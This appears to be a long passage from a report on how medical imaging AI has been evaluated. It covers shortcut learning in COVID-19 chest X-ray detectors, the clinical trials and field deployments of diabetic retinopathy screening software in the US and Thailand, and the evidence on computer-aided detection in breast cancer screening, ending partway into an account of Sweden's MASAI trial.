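Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison group from a public collection of pneumonia X-rays whose patients were all between one and five years old. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a model can score very well by telling children from adults. A radiologist who opened a handful of the images would have recognised small children's chests. But a data curator, whose job is to know where each file came from, would have found the age range in the collection's description without medical training, and a statistician would have found it by asking for a table of ages. Of the 37 deep-learning papers, 26 did not report the demographics of their training and test groups.

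Merged image collections were a problem for data curators rather than radiologists. Roberts and colleagues call collections "Frankenstein datasets" when they are assembled from other collections and released under a new name. The makers of one such dataset combined several collections without realising that one already contained another. The same X-ray can then appear in both the training and test data, and a model can score well on it through memorisation. One team claimed external validation on a collection that already included both of the collections it had trained on. A radiologist looking through thousands of X-rays would be unlikely to notice a repeat, whereas software that compares files can find exact copies in minutes. Cropped or compressed copies take more work to find.

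Public collections also had doubtful labels. Many let anyone upload an image and call it COVID-19, where a curator would have asked for proof of the diagnosis. Some images were taken from journal articles, which tend to print striking cases, so severe disease was probably over-represented. This matters because a detector is most useful early in the illness, when the signs are faint, and it takes a clinician to recognize that.

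Patients too ill to stand have their X-rays taken from front to back, while others usually have them taken from back to front. The two views look different, so a model can learn to identify the view instead of the disease. Any radiographer knows about this difference, but a programmer working from image files could easily miss it. Of all the faults described in the review, this one seems the hardest to catch without clinical knowledge.

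Some teams decided which patients had COVID-19 by looking at the same images they then gave the model, which almost guarantees good agreement. Others compared their model with RT-PCR after using RT-PCR to set the labels. This can't show that the model is better, because every disagreement counts as the model's mistake. A statistician should object to both practices, and so should a clinician who knows that RT-PCR misses infections.

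Checking for external validation is a statistician's job. Forty-seven of the 61 papers tested only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an external test, including the one whose test set contained its training data. Nearly all the papers that reported sensitivity and specificity left out the threshold used to calculate them, so another hospital could not have repeated the check that revealed the Adelaide hip model's problems at Stanford. Samples were also small. Of the 32 diagnostic models with clear image counts, 19 were developed on fewer than 2,000 images.

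In the spring of 2020, data from a second hospital were hard to find, and a statistician could only have pointed out that they were missing. But any team could have run its COVID-19 detector on X-rays taken before the pandemic, as Roberts and colleagues recommend. Every positive result on those images would be false.

### An experiment on shortcuts

The review lists reasons to distrust the models, but it does not show what they had learned. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), of the University of Washington, tested this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They rebuilt a typical model, using the same kind of network and training procedure, instead of testing the published models themselves. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they audited hundreds of variants because chance in training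 produces different models from the same procedure.

The researchers assembled two datasets. Dataset I followed common practice, taking its 408 COVID-19 X-rays from a public collection of journal figures and other online images and its negative X-rays from the whole of ChestX-ray14. Dataset II, which was meant to be fairer, had 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays and 96,270 negative ones, all from the Valencia region of Spain and released by overlapping research teams. The researchers trained models on each dataset, then tested them on unseen X-rays from the same dataset and on the other dataset.

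The models trained on Dataset I did very well on test images from that dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. If that means half of the margin over guessing, an AUC close to 1 would fall to about 0.75. Models trained on Dataset II also did well on their own dataset and poorly on outside data, which surprised the researchers. In Dataset II, which was Spanish, the negatives came from one hospital, while the positives came from several and from a later period, so the models could still have used these differences to separate the two groups.

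DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. The task itself might have differed, since the images from journals probably showed obvious disease, while some Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but clear lungs. To test this, the team relabelled the Spanish X-rays, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

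Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a model's output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left or right. A second kind of network, trained to make a negative X-ray look positive and vice versa, altered the lungs in a medically sensible way, but it also frequently added or removed these letters.

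Maps of this kind can mislead, so the study's most convincing evidence comes from X-rays that the team edited. In one pair of images, they swapped the left-right letters between a positive and a negative patient. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive patient. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size had much less effect. The model's odds may have little to do with real risk, but they changed with the style of a letter, which no doctor would use to make a diagnosis.

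External validation would have missed some of these shortcuts. The models could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray was taken front to back or back to front, on images from hospitals they had never seen. If COVID-19 patients at both the training and external hospitals are more often men, or more often lying in bed, a model can use those facts and appear to generalise. Chest drains in pneumothorax X-rays caused the same problem. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. They want developers to examine what a model relies on before any clinical use, and that examination still requires someone who knows where radiologists look for COVID-19.

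In the University of Washington's *Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on shortcuts* (2021), DeGrave said hospitals were unlikely to have widely deployed these COVID-19 imaging models, with the possible exception of COVID-Net. The main harm was probably wasted effort.

### Was the lack of clinicians to blame?

The University of Cambridge's account of the review lists the absence of radiologists and clinicians as a widespread flaw. That view deserves some weight because it comes from people who had read the papers. But Roberts and colleagues did not record who was on each team among the seven kinds of information they extracted from the 61 papers. Their data therefore cannot be used to compare teams with and without clinicians.

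The papers' data sources offer some indirect evidence of what clinicians contributed. Thirty-two of the 61 papers used private data, mostly from hospitals in China, and a team can rarely get hospital images without a colleague at the hospital. These papers had better labels. The outcome labels were at low risk of bias in 23 of the 32, while the risk was unclear in 27 of the 32 papers that used public data (three papers used both kinds). None of the 32 papers with private data produced a usable model. If access to a hospital is a fair sign of clinical involvement, clinicians improved the labels but did not fix the other faults. It is an imperfect sign, since a doctor who supplies scans may not have seen the study design.

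*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* offers better support for the clinicians. The team built programs that look for particular shortcuts and ran them on four COVID-19 X-ray collections. COVIDx, assembled by computer scientists, contained shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals did not. Four collections is a very small sample, and the medical professionals also had direct access to hospital archives, so it is hard to separate the effect of their judgement from that of their better data. One of the three came from the Valencian group that supplied the COVID-19 images for Dataset II, and good curation of one collection doesn't help if a developer takes the comparison patients from somewhere else.

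Wynants and colleagues' final review suggests that statisticians were the experts these models most needed. Of the 606 prognostic models, 87% were at high risk of bias in the statistical analysis, compared with 18% in the choice of patients and 4% in the inputs. A quarter were sound in everything except the analysis, so their teams had collected adequate data but analysed it badly. The median model was trained on 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome it was meant to predict. Imaging models had a different weak point, patient selection, but only ten of the 61 had a sound analysis.

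Haste explains only some of these faults. James Rudd, a Cambridge physician and one of the review's senior authors, said that some publications were no doubt rushed, but the same faults appear in work that nobody had to hurry. Zech's team described the hospital shortcut in 2018. *Deploying clinical machine learning* (Lu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of 130 AI devices approved by the US regulator, 93 of which had no publicly reported test at more than one site. The models in the living review improved only slightly over time. By February 2021, 5% had a low risk of bias, and the reviewers had by then stopped adding preprints.

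Poor data was a bigger obstacle than a lack of expertise. No team could have built a reliable detector from 408 COVID-19 images, most of them from journals, however many radiologists it had. A radiologist or statistician might still have persuaded the team not to publish its model.

The rewards for publishing probably explain why so many researchers went ahead, although neither review measured those rewards. Lu and colleagues, who interviewed staff at a Boston centre that develops clinical tools, argue that researchers neglect clinical context in favour of high scores and technical novelty on standard datasets. Roberts and colleagues worry that whole fields end up fitting their models to one public dataset as researchers compete to beat the last score on it. Researchers also evidently found building a new model more attractive than checking an existing one. The living review found 381 new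 prognostic models, and all 22 of the external validations at low risk of bias came from one study at one British centre.

This evidence suggests that the lack of a clinician could explain the use of children's X-rays and the development of detectors that nobody needed by the autumn. It is a poor explanation for the duplicate images, tiny samples and lack of external testing. A panel of doctors alone would probably have approved many of these models. For most of the models, journal peer review was the closest thing to an expert panel, and Roberts and colleagues recommend that journals choose reviewers from both medicine and machine learning.

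### Reporting and appraisal standards since 2020

Guidance existed when the pandemic began. TRIPOD, a list of what a paper on a prediction model should report, dated from 2015. PROBAST, which both groups of reviewers used to judge risk of bias, dated from 2019, and CLAIM appeared in early 2020. TRIPOD and PROBAST were written mainly for conventional statistical models, and some of their questions suited deep learning poorly. Roberts and colleagues could not judge bias in the inputs for 38 of the 61 imaging papers, because the networks had learned their own features from the images.

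Several groups have since rewritten the rules:

| Year | Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI | Plans and reports of clinical trials of AI tools |
| 2022 | DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale use with real patients |
| 2024 | TRIPOD+AI | Reports of prediction models, replacing the 2015 list |
| 2024 | CLAIM, revised | Reports of AI in medical imaging |
| 2025 | PROBAST+AI | Judging the quality and risk of bias of prediction models |
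| 2025 | STARD-AI | Reports of diagnostic accuracy studies of AI |

TRIPOD+AI would have made some of the 2020 faults hard to hide. Its checklist includes a description of the patients from each data source, which would have shown that one group was under six years old. It also includes the qualifications of anyone who made a label that depends on judgement. PROBAST+AI has separate questions about a model's development and its testing, so a reader can criticize a weak test without rejecting the model.

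All of these checklists depend on authors, journals and reviewers choosing to use them. TRIPOD had been available for five years when the COVID-19 papers began to appear, but most studies in the living review were still poorly reported. A team without a clinician could also satisfy a reporting checklist in full by stating that it had none.

Some of the curator's work is now automatic. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* introduced AutoQC, a free set of programs that summarises a large X-ray collection and selects a subset for people to check. Its developers built it with images that radiologists had annotated, and cite shortcut learning in the COVID-19 models as a major reason for needing it.

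*Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a review from October 2025, still repeats the original scores. It reports AUCs of up to 0.95 for AI on COVID-19 images, with sensitivity and specificity above 90%, and describes the technology as reliable support for clinicians' decisions.

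## Diabetic eye screening in the United States and Thailand

Hospitals probably put few of the COVID-19 detectors to use. Two models used to screen people with diabetes for eye damage have gone much further into clinical use. Retina specialists worked on both for years before any patient relied on them. A specialist in Iowa developed IDx-DR, and Google developed the other model with eye hospitals in India and Thailand.

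### Screening by photograph

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The earliest sign is usually a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel that looks like a red dot. Damaged vessels can then bleed or leak fatty deposits, and in the most advanced ("proliferative") stage the eye grows fragile new vessels. Fluid can also collect in the macula, the part of the retina that gives detailed vision, and this macular oedema can threaten sight at any stage.

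Treatment for diabetic retinopathy works best early, when many patients have not noticed any symptoms. Health services therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes at regular intervals, and trained staff grade the pictures. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that, for the first time in at least five decades, the disease is no longer the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults in England. In the United States, fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended.

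Graders commonly rate diabetic retinopathy on a five-point scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. The boundary between mild and moderate matters most, because American guidance recommends that people below it return in a year and that people above it get closer follow-up or treatment. An eye with only microaneurysms has mild disease, but a single small haemorrhage makes it moderate. Both look like red dots, and a speck of dust on the camera lens can be mistaken for either.

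Graders disagree considerably as a result. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which the kappa between graders ranged from 0.40 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement can determine whether a patient is sent to a specialist or waits a year. It also makes a developer's training labels and test answers depend on who did the grading.

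### A specialist's design

Michael Abràmoff, a retina specialist and computer scientist at the University of Iowa, worked on automated grading for almost two decades and founded the company IDx to sell it. IDx-DR has separate detectors for signs of diabetic eye disease that eye doctors have recognised for about a century, including microaneurysms, haemorrhages and fatty deposits, whereas the chest X-ray models described earlier mostly learned from whole images. IDx-DR's developers trained the detectors on more than a million small patches of retinal images. A separately trained program combines their outputs into one result.

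Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) argue in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that this design should be less prone to racial bias, because haemorrhages look the same in patients of any ethnic group. They also argue that because the detectors overlap, a small disturbance in the image is less likely to change the answer. One could add that a detector trained on patches of retina has fewer chances to learn a shortcut, such as recognising which hospital took the picture.

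These are good arguments, but the trial did not compare IDx-DR with a version that learned from whole images. It found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on accuracy, but with only 198 diseased patients it could have missed a modest difference. Specificity was higher in people over 65, probably because, as the developers suggested, younger retinas often have a shiny surface layer that the software can mistake for fatty deposits.

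### The trial of 900 patients

IDx tested the system in 2017 at ten primary care practices across the United States. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Existing staff at each practice took the photographs. They had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training.

The reference standard came from the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has graded retinal images for many of the major trials of diabetic eye treatments. Its certified photographers took a second set of pictures of each patient, in stereo and covering more than twice the area of retina that IDx-DR examined. Three readers graded these pictures by majority vote without knowing the software's results. Patients also had an OCT scan, which measures the thickness of the retina and can show swelling that a photograph misses.

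The company paid for the trial and Abràmoff had a stake in the result, so it matters that an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept the results and images from the company until the end. The trial team agreed on the targets beforehand with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval | Value the trial had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
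| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% |

The disease in question was "more than mild" retinopathy, meaning moderate or worse retinopathy, or macular oedema. Both results beat their targets, but the statistical test was less demanding, requiring the data only to rule out a true sensitivity of 75%. The data did so comfortably, but did not rule out a true sensitivity of 82% or 83%, a little below the target.

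The software caught 173 of 198 patients with the disease and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 without it, so about 73% of its positive results were correct. That figure would probably be somewhat lower in an ordinary practice, because the trial deliberately recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes. The software flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Abràmoff and colleagues note that in earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as judged by the same grading scale.

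An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test. The experts in that test graded the same pictures that the software analyzed, so disease outside the frame could not lower its score. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the fall to 87% partly to the better reference standard and partly to the more ordinary patients and less experienced photographers. A developer seeking a high sensitivity would therefore have had a reason to use the weaker standard.

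Even the Wisconsin readers, working from photographs, identified only six of the 19 patients whose OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula. More graders or longer discussion would not have helped much with the other 13, because the evidence came from the OCT scans.

### What the 2018 authorisation allowed

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Abràmoff and colleagues describe it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. Staff take the photographs and the software gives a result during the visit. No clinician has to interpret the images or check the result, and patients who test positive are referred to an eye specialist. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports that the manufacturer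 assumes liability by contract, which it calls exceptional.

If no specialist looks at the images, other diseases can go unnoticed. In the trial, the Wisconsin readers noted an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 patients, and signs that can point to macular degeneration in 26. The software did not flag six of the first group or 13 of the second. It was not built to find either condition, and the numbers are very small. But a patient who is told the eye test was negative may well assume that their eyes are healthy.

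The software also cannot always give a result. It returned "insufficient image quality" for 33 of the 852 patients whom Wisconsin had graded (4%), and ten of those 33 had the disease. To keep the figure that low, staff had to make at least two further attempts with about a quarter of patients, and a similar share needed eye drops to widen their pupils, which can take half an hour. Trial volunteers will usually accept this, but a crowded clinic may not have the time.

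Elsewhere, specialists stay involved in some cases. Retinal Physician describes an evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes in England, which concluded that software could cost-effectively replace the first human grader. People would still examine every positive case and a random 10% of the negatives. This would take more specialist time, but it would let a screening service regularly check what the software was missing.

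### Settling disagreements among specialists

Google designed its system to grade whole images. For the first version, ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded each training image independently, and the majority grade became the standard for testing. Krause and colleagues then asked whether a majority vote was good enough.

Three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 photographs, then discussed every disagreement, partly in live sessions, until all three agreed, a process called adjudication. Measured against the agreed grades, each specialist alone had caught between 74% and 82% of the moderate or worse cases, and their majority vote had caught 88%. The majority missed 25 of the 210 cases and had graded 22 of those as entirely free of disease.

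The discussions also showed why the specialists had differed. They learned to recognise dust and lens marks that recurred across many pictures. They found the written definitions ambiguous in some cases, such as an eye with numerous haemorrhages that could count as moderate or severe. Some had used a wider circle around the macula than others when deciding whether fatty deposits were close enough to matter. All three said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice.

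This changed how accurate the software appeared to be. The table gives AUCs for detecting moderate or worse disease.

| Reference standard | Original model | Original model, sharper images | Full new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Agreed answers after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

Judging by majority vote slightly overstated the original model's performance. The choice between majority vote and agreed answers mattered more for mild disease. Sharper images seemed to add only about 1% to the score when judged by majority vote, but they raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when judged by the agreed answers. Sharper images ought to help because a microaneurysm may fill less than one pixel in a small image, but a team relying on majority votes might have concluded that they were hardly worth the effort.

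The rise from 0.942 to 0.986 reflects more than adjudication, because the new model also had sharper images, a newer network design and far more training data, about 1.6 million images. Krause and colleagues used adjudicated labels only to choose the model's settings, on a set of 3,737 images, and did not measure what those labels contributed on their own. Still, the approach saved specialists' time, because three of them could settle the labels for a few thousand images and leave the rest to ordinary graders.

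Specialists can also agree and be wrong, and nobody outside the group checked the judgments of these three. The photographs also limited what the graders could see, as in Wisconsin. A single flat photograph does not show swelling, so Google's graders inferred macular oedema from fatty deposits.

### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for around 4.5 million people with diabetes, and the health ministry aimed to screen 60% of those people each year. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* cites a 2017 report that put coverage at about 50%. Nurses took the photographs and emailed them in batches to an ophthalmologist elsewhere, so a patient could wait up to ten weeks for a result.

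Google's system appeared ready when tested on 25,326 archived images from the Thai programme. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system's false-negative rate was 23 percentage points lower than that of the programme's own graders, while its false-positive rate was only 2 points higher. The first author, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk, is a retina specialist at Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok, so the project had local medical expertise.

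Google then put the system into clinics and sent researchers to study how it was used. Over eight months, they observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). Emma Beede, a user-experience researcher, led the fieldwork.

The system rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) explains that Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a certain standard, while the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Retinal cameras work best in a dark room, where the pupil opens wide, and a busy clinic may not have one available.

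The internet connection also caused delays, because the system sent each photograph to a remote computer for analysis. At one clinic, where patients had been waiting since six in the morning, the staff screened only ten in the first two hours.

If a patient's photograph was rejected as ungradable, the study's rules required the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. That could mean a long journey and a day's lost wages for someone whose eyes might be healthy. Nurses tried retaking or editing pictures so that they would be accepted. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because of the time, cost and travel involved.

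The accuracy figures would not have shown any of this. An AUC is calculated only from patients who receive a score, and Krause and colleagues calculated theirs on the 1,813 photographs that the specialists considered fully gradable, leaving out 7% of the test set.

Retina specialists had labeled the project's data carefully, and the labels seem to have been good enough. The project lacked the nurses' knowledge of the light in the screening room, the morning queue and how far patients would have to travel. A panel of retina specialists could reasonably have approved the system based on the 2019 results. To object, someone would have had to know what happens when a nurse has forty people waiting and the software rejects one picture in five.

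The nurses believed that many rejected images showed healthy eyes, but they were not necessarily right, and the cautious rule had a medical basis. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a finding that half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease. It also reports that trained readers called from 3% to 27% of images ungradable, so the software had no agreed standard to copy. Judging the rule required both the specialists' knowledge of the danger of accepting a poor image and the nurses' knowledge of the drawbacks of rejecting one.

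Nurses interviewed by Beede and colleagues complained that doctors dismissed their readings of retinal photographs. "They don't believe us," one said. Several hoped that the software's results would support their readings. Doctors who discount a nurse's reading of a photograph may also discount her opinion on whether to buy the software, which is a reason to give nurses a formal place on a panel instead of expecting them to speak up.

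### What changed afterwards

The field study arguably served its purpose. Google ran it before releasing the system widely, published the embarrassing results and acted on them. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team changed the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records and referred only patients who needed it. The team also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adapting the model to imperfect pictures. The reported change was to the procedure around the model, and it gave some work back to the specialists whom the software was supposed to relieve.

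Nurses also saw benefits, because they could tell patients about a positive result immediately and refer them sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

The full clinical results came two years later. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The software gave its answer during the visit, and a regional retina specialist checked every image as a precaution. Judged against adjudicated answers from another group of retina specialists, the two did as follows on disease that threatened sight:

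| | Software | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

In working clinics, the model detected more disease than the specialists without raising more false alarms. This does not show that the problems of the field study had gone away. The trial screened patients between December 2018 and March 2020, before Beede and colleagues published, so it did not test a repaired system. It also excluded people whose eyes the staff could not photograph. It referred 31.5% of patients, a figure that combines eye disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight.

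Yuan and Lee, two ophthalmology researchers at the University of Washington, made a broader criticism in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022). They accepted the accuracy result but called the supposed advantages, such as patients being more likely to keep a specialist appointment after an instant result, "implied but unproven". They also said that slow connections still had no validated solution, and that finding more disease helps only if the health system has specialists to treat it.

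Better evidence on appointments has since come from other countries. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) describes a trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania, run by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and a Tanzanian medical centre. Among those who needed referral, 35.9% of the AI-screened group saw a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard-screening group. The gain was large, but nearly two-thirds of the AI group still had not gone. *Diabetic retinopathy screening with automated retinal image analysis* reports a similar rise, from 18.7% to 55.4% at one year, after an American clinic serving low-income patients introduced automated screening. Other changes at the clinic could explain part of that rise, because the study compared the clinic with its own past.

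### Use in 2025 and 2026

IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker is now Digital Diagnostics. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to the 2026 review. The company has also developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera that needs one picture per eye instead of two. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a company-funded trial of this version at eight US primary care sites in 2023.

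By October 2024, Google's system had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide (Google, *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*). Google was licensing the model to three companies in India and Thailand, which still needed local regulatory approval. Together they aimed to provide six million free screenings over ten years. About a million of those are for Thailand, according to Jackie Wang's (2025) announcement for Google's Thai office, *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings*. That is 100,000 a year in a country where, by Wang's count, six million people have diabetes. Meeting the ministry's 60% goal would take 3.6 million screenings a year, so the programme would supply about 3% of them.

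Google has kept checking the system since its release. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) evaluated its use at Aravind Eye Hospital on a sample of about 1% of the photographs in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. Virmani, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) drew on the work in both countries in *Lessons learned from translating AI from development to deployment in healthcare*. Google's summary of that article, *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, advises developers to have experts settle difficult labels, train on images as imperfect as those from real clinics, and design the software around its users.

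## Breast cancer screening: from early computer aids to randomised trials

Unlike IDx-DR, which gives its answer without a specialist, most breast-screening software has marked or scored images for a radiologist to judge. American radiologists have worked this way since the late 1990s, so breast screening has an unusually long record of what happens when a specialist makes the final decision.

### The first computer aids

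In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) so that the radiologist can look at them again. In 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

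Early laboratory studies showed that the programs could mark the cancers on selected mammograms, but not whether radiologists who saw the marks would find more cancers in ordinary practice.

Two large American studies tested that. Both linked mammograms to cancer registries, so the researchers could count the cancers that radiologists missed as well as those they found. The first, published in 2007, covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced the software during that time. The second, published in 2015, covered digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 and compared 495,818 that radiologists read with the software to 129,807 that they read without it.

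| | 2007 study, seven facilities before the software | The same facilities after | 2015 study, without the software | 2015 study, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the 2007 study, radiologists recalled women for further tests after 13.2% of mammograms once they had the software, up from 10.1%. The biopsy rate rose by a fifth, but the cancer detection rate barely changed. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because it is based on only 156 cancers recorded after the software arrived. NEJM Clinician summarises a larger follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms, in which specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and sensitivity did not change.

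The 2015 study found no gain on any measure of accuracy. Among the 107 radiologists who used the software only some of the time, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. The researchers urged caution about this comparison because it covers only some of the radiologists, and they may have used the software more on difficult mammograms. Still, the result does not support the idea that the software can only help.

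False marks are part of the explanation. Even on the most optimistic estimate, the software would reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist has to dismiss the false marks without also dismissing the one on the cancer. Missing marks may also have done harm, since radiologists in an earlier experiment were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if the software had not marked it.

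By 2015 American insurers and patients were spending more than $400 million a year on the software. A qualified radiologist had judged every mammogram it was used on. But Congress had required Medicare to cover the software, and the payments did not depend on evidence that it helped in practice.

### Two readers, and the cancers between rounds

American radiologists usually read screening mammograms alone. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In Norway, for example, the two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 to 5. If either gives a score of 2 or more, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure and uses ten years of its results.

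Double reading finds more small cancers than single reading, but it requires twice as many readings, which is a problem in countries short of breast radiologists. A British trial therefore tested whether the early software could replace the second reader. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, enrolled 31,057 women and compared the two methods on matched readings. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with the software found 198, with slightly more recalls. This was a much better result than the American studies found, but they had tested whether the software improves one radiologist's reading in everyday use, not whether it can replace a second radiologist.

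Two readers still miss some cancers. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a mammogram was reported clear, have a worse outlook on average than cancers found at screening. Larsen and colleagues studied 117,709 Norwegian examinations, in which screening found 737 cancers and another 200 appeared within two years. Some of those 200 were probably invisible on the mammogram and others were overlooked.

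Interval cancers also matter because the number of cancers found can be misleading. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment the woman did not need. A program that finds more cancers may therefore be saving lives, adding to overdiagnosis, or both. If it also reduces interval cancers, some of the extra cancers it found must have been ones that would soon have caused symptoms.

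### The committee that held back

By 2020, studies were comparing a new generation of software based on deep learning favourably with radiologists. The UK National Screening Committee, an expert group that advises ministers in the four UK countries, commissioned the University of Warwick to review the evidence. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) found 12 eligible studies covering 131,822 women. None had tested the software prospectively, on women as they came for screening.

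Three of the studies ran software on stored mammograms from 79,910 women and compared its results with the original radiologists' decisions. Of the 36 systems tested, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists who reached a consensus. In five smaller studies, the software, alone or as an aid, did better than a single radiologist. But those five covered only 1,086 women, and the radiologists were reading in a laboratory. Of those women, 520 had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in a real screening programme.

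The figure of 34 out of 36 is weak evidence about the best software on sale, because only three of the 36 systems were commercial products. The method was also biased against the software. Women had biopsies mainly if the original radiologists had recalled them, so a cancer that a program flagged and the radiologists missed counted in the program's favour only if it was found during follow-up. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

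Three other studies simulated triage, in which software picks out the mammograms that no radiologist needs to see. The software excluded 53%, 45% and 50% of low-risk women from radiologist review, but also 10%, 4% and 0% of the cancers that radiologists had found. A screening programme could accept the third result but probably not the first.

The committee decided against using AI in the national programme. Its *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021) gives several reasons, including the lack of good British studies and uncertainty about how well the software finds different types of cancer or works in different ethnic groups. Another reason was that nobody knew how radiologists would behave when working with the software, and the American experience shows why that mattered.

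The UK National Screening Committee's *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021) gave developers goals by describing evidence that could change the committee's mind. This included evidence that software could replace scarce readers, cost less or find more early cancers without causing unnecessary tests. The committee's AI task group included clinicians, AI specialists and members of the public.

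The committee invited comments from 58 people and organisations and received eight responses. Hologic, which makes mammography equipment, accepted that the lack of British data ruled out immediate use but urged the committee to introduce the software gradually, starting with triage. The committee replied that this was unlikely to be feasible, because each way of using the software raises its own problems that need studying first. A radiologist at the Royal Marsden, a London cancer hospital, listed practical matters that the studies had not covered and that a panel of statisticians alone might have missed: breast implants, poor-quality images, and women whose larger breasts need more than the standard four images.

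After the decision, the government withdrew its *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021) and replaced it with the committee's review and position statement. In May 2023 the UK National Screening Committee (2023) invited researchers to apply to lead a prospective study.

### Sweden's trial

Swedish researchers had already begun the kind of study the committee wanted. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women in the country's screening programme to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by software. Kristina Lång, a breast radiologist at Lund University, led the trial.

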